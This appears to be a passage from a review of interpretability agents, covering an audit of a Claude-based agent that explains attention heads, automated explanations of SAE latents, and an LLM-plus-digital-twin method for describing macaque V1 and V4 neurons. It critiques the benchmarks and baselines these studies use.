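*AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA too expensive to run on the thousands of latents in an SAE, but affordable once another method has narrowed them down to a handful.

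It is less clear that choosing its own experiments makes an agent more accurate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain parts of language models, mostly attention heads, that earlier researchers had already studied. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per part. They also gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and had it write each explanation in one pass. The two methods did about equally well across six tasks.

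This doesn't contradict MAIA's success on the dog breeds. GPT-4V had no experimental results when it labelled the dog neurons, but the one-pass model in the audit had results from interventions that used randomly chosen inputs. The audit therefore tested whether an agent chooses better experiments than a fixed recipe, not whether experiments are better than passive observation.

Haklay and colleagues also found that matching published explanations is an unreliable test. The agent's underlying model had apparently memorised the findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. Earlier work had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new texts that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Synthetic neurons avoid both problems because the correct answer is known and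 researchers can always build new ones.

*Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar result for SAE latents. It examines the automatic explanations of 50 latents in Gemma-2 and judges that 38% of them failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others described inputs when the latent mainly affected the output. An agent built to fix these problems only matched the scores of the standard one-pass method, and human experts scored lower than both. Either the experts' explanations were worse or the scores don't measure what makes an explanation good. In the second case, any improvement from an agent would also be hard to detect.

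### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied a related method to biological neurons. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area that responds to more complex shapes. A living neuron can't be tested on a million images, so they used "digital twins", neural networks that predict each cell's response to an image and were trained on recordings made while monkeys looked at pictures.

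Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, first captions images in enough detail for someone to recreate them. The twin then predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet images, and Gemini reads the captions of the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. Gemini uses these captions to write a hypothesis about what excites the neuron and, if the neuron has enough baseline activity, another about what suppresses it. Finally, Gemini turns each hypothesis into 15 prompts, an image generator makes pictures from them, and the twin predicts the neuron's response to those pictures.

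The researchers rotated, shifted and resized each generated image to find the version with the most extreme response. They did the same with random images as a baseline. The table shows the share of neurons whose predicted response passed each threshold, measured against the responses to the ImageNet images:

| Area | Threshold | Images from the hypothesis | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
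| V4 | Above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The hypotheses clearly contain information about what drives the neurons, but the baseline probably makes the contrast look too large. According to the paper, a neuron passes if its best generated image crosses the threshold. The best of 15 random ImageNet images would be above the 95th percentile about 54% of the time, even without rotation or resizing. The baseline of 8.8% suggests that the random images weren't scored by the best of 15, as the generated images were. The results for the 99th percentile are more convincing, since the best of 15 random images would pass only about 14% of the time.

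The V1 results can also be partly checked against known answers. Neuroscientists established decades ago that V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles and to fine or coarse patterns, and the hypotheses described these properties although the method had no built-in knowledge of V1. Verbal descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons worked less well. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different images may suppress such a neuron, so one description can't cover them all, or that language and image generators handle exact angles and spacings poorly.

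Unlike MAIA, this system writes each hypothesis once and never revises it. The generated images test whether the described features are enough to activate the neuron strongly, but not whether other features would also do so. The high pass rates are therefore evidence that short descriptions can identify something that activates most of these neurons, but much weaker evidence that most of them are monosemantic.

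The percentages also cover only neurons whose twins predicted their recorded responses well enough, which was 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The 96.1% in V4 corresponds to 197 of about 394 recorded neurons. The excluded neurons may be harder to describe as well as harder to predict.

Each V4 twin is a weighted combination of units in a ResNet-50, an artificial image network, with weights fitted to the monkey's responses, so the study is partly an interpretation of directions in that network. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the twins, the captioning model and the image generator learned from similar pictures and may share biases. The random-image baseline shows that shared biases can't explain the whole result, but it doesn't show that the result would hold for images unlike those in ImageNet.

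Twins of a similar design predicted real responses to artificial images in earlier experiments, which makes the results more credible. Lad and colleagues did not show their generated images to the monkeys, and they call doing so an essential next step.
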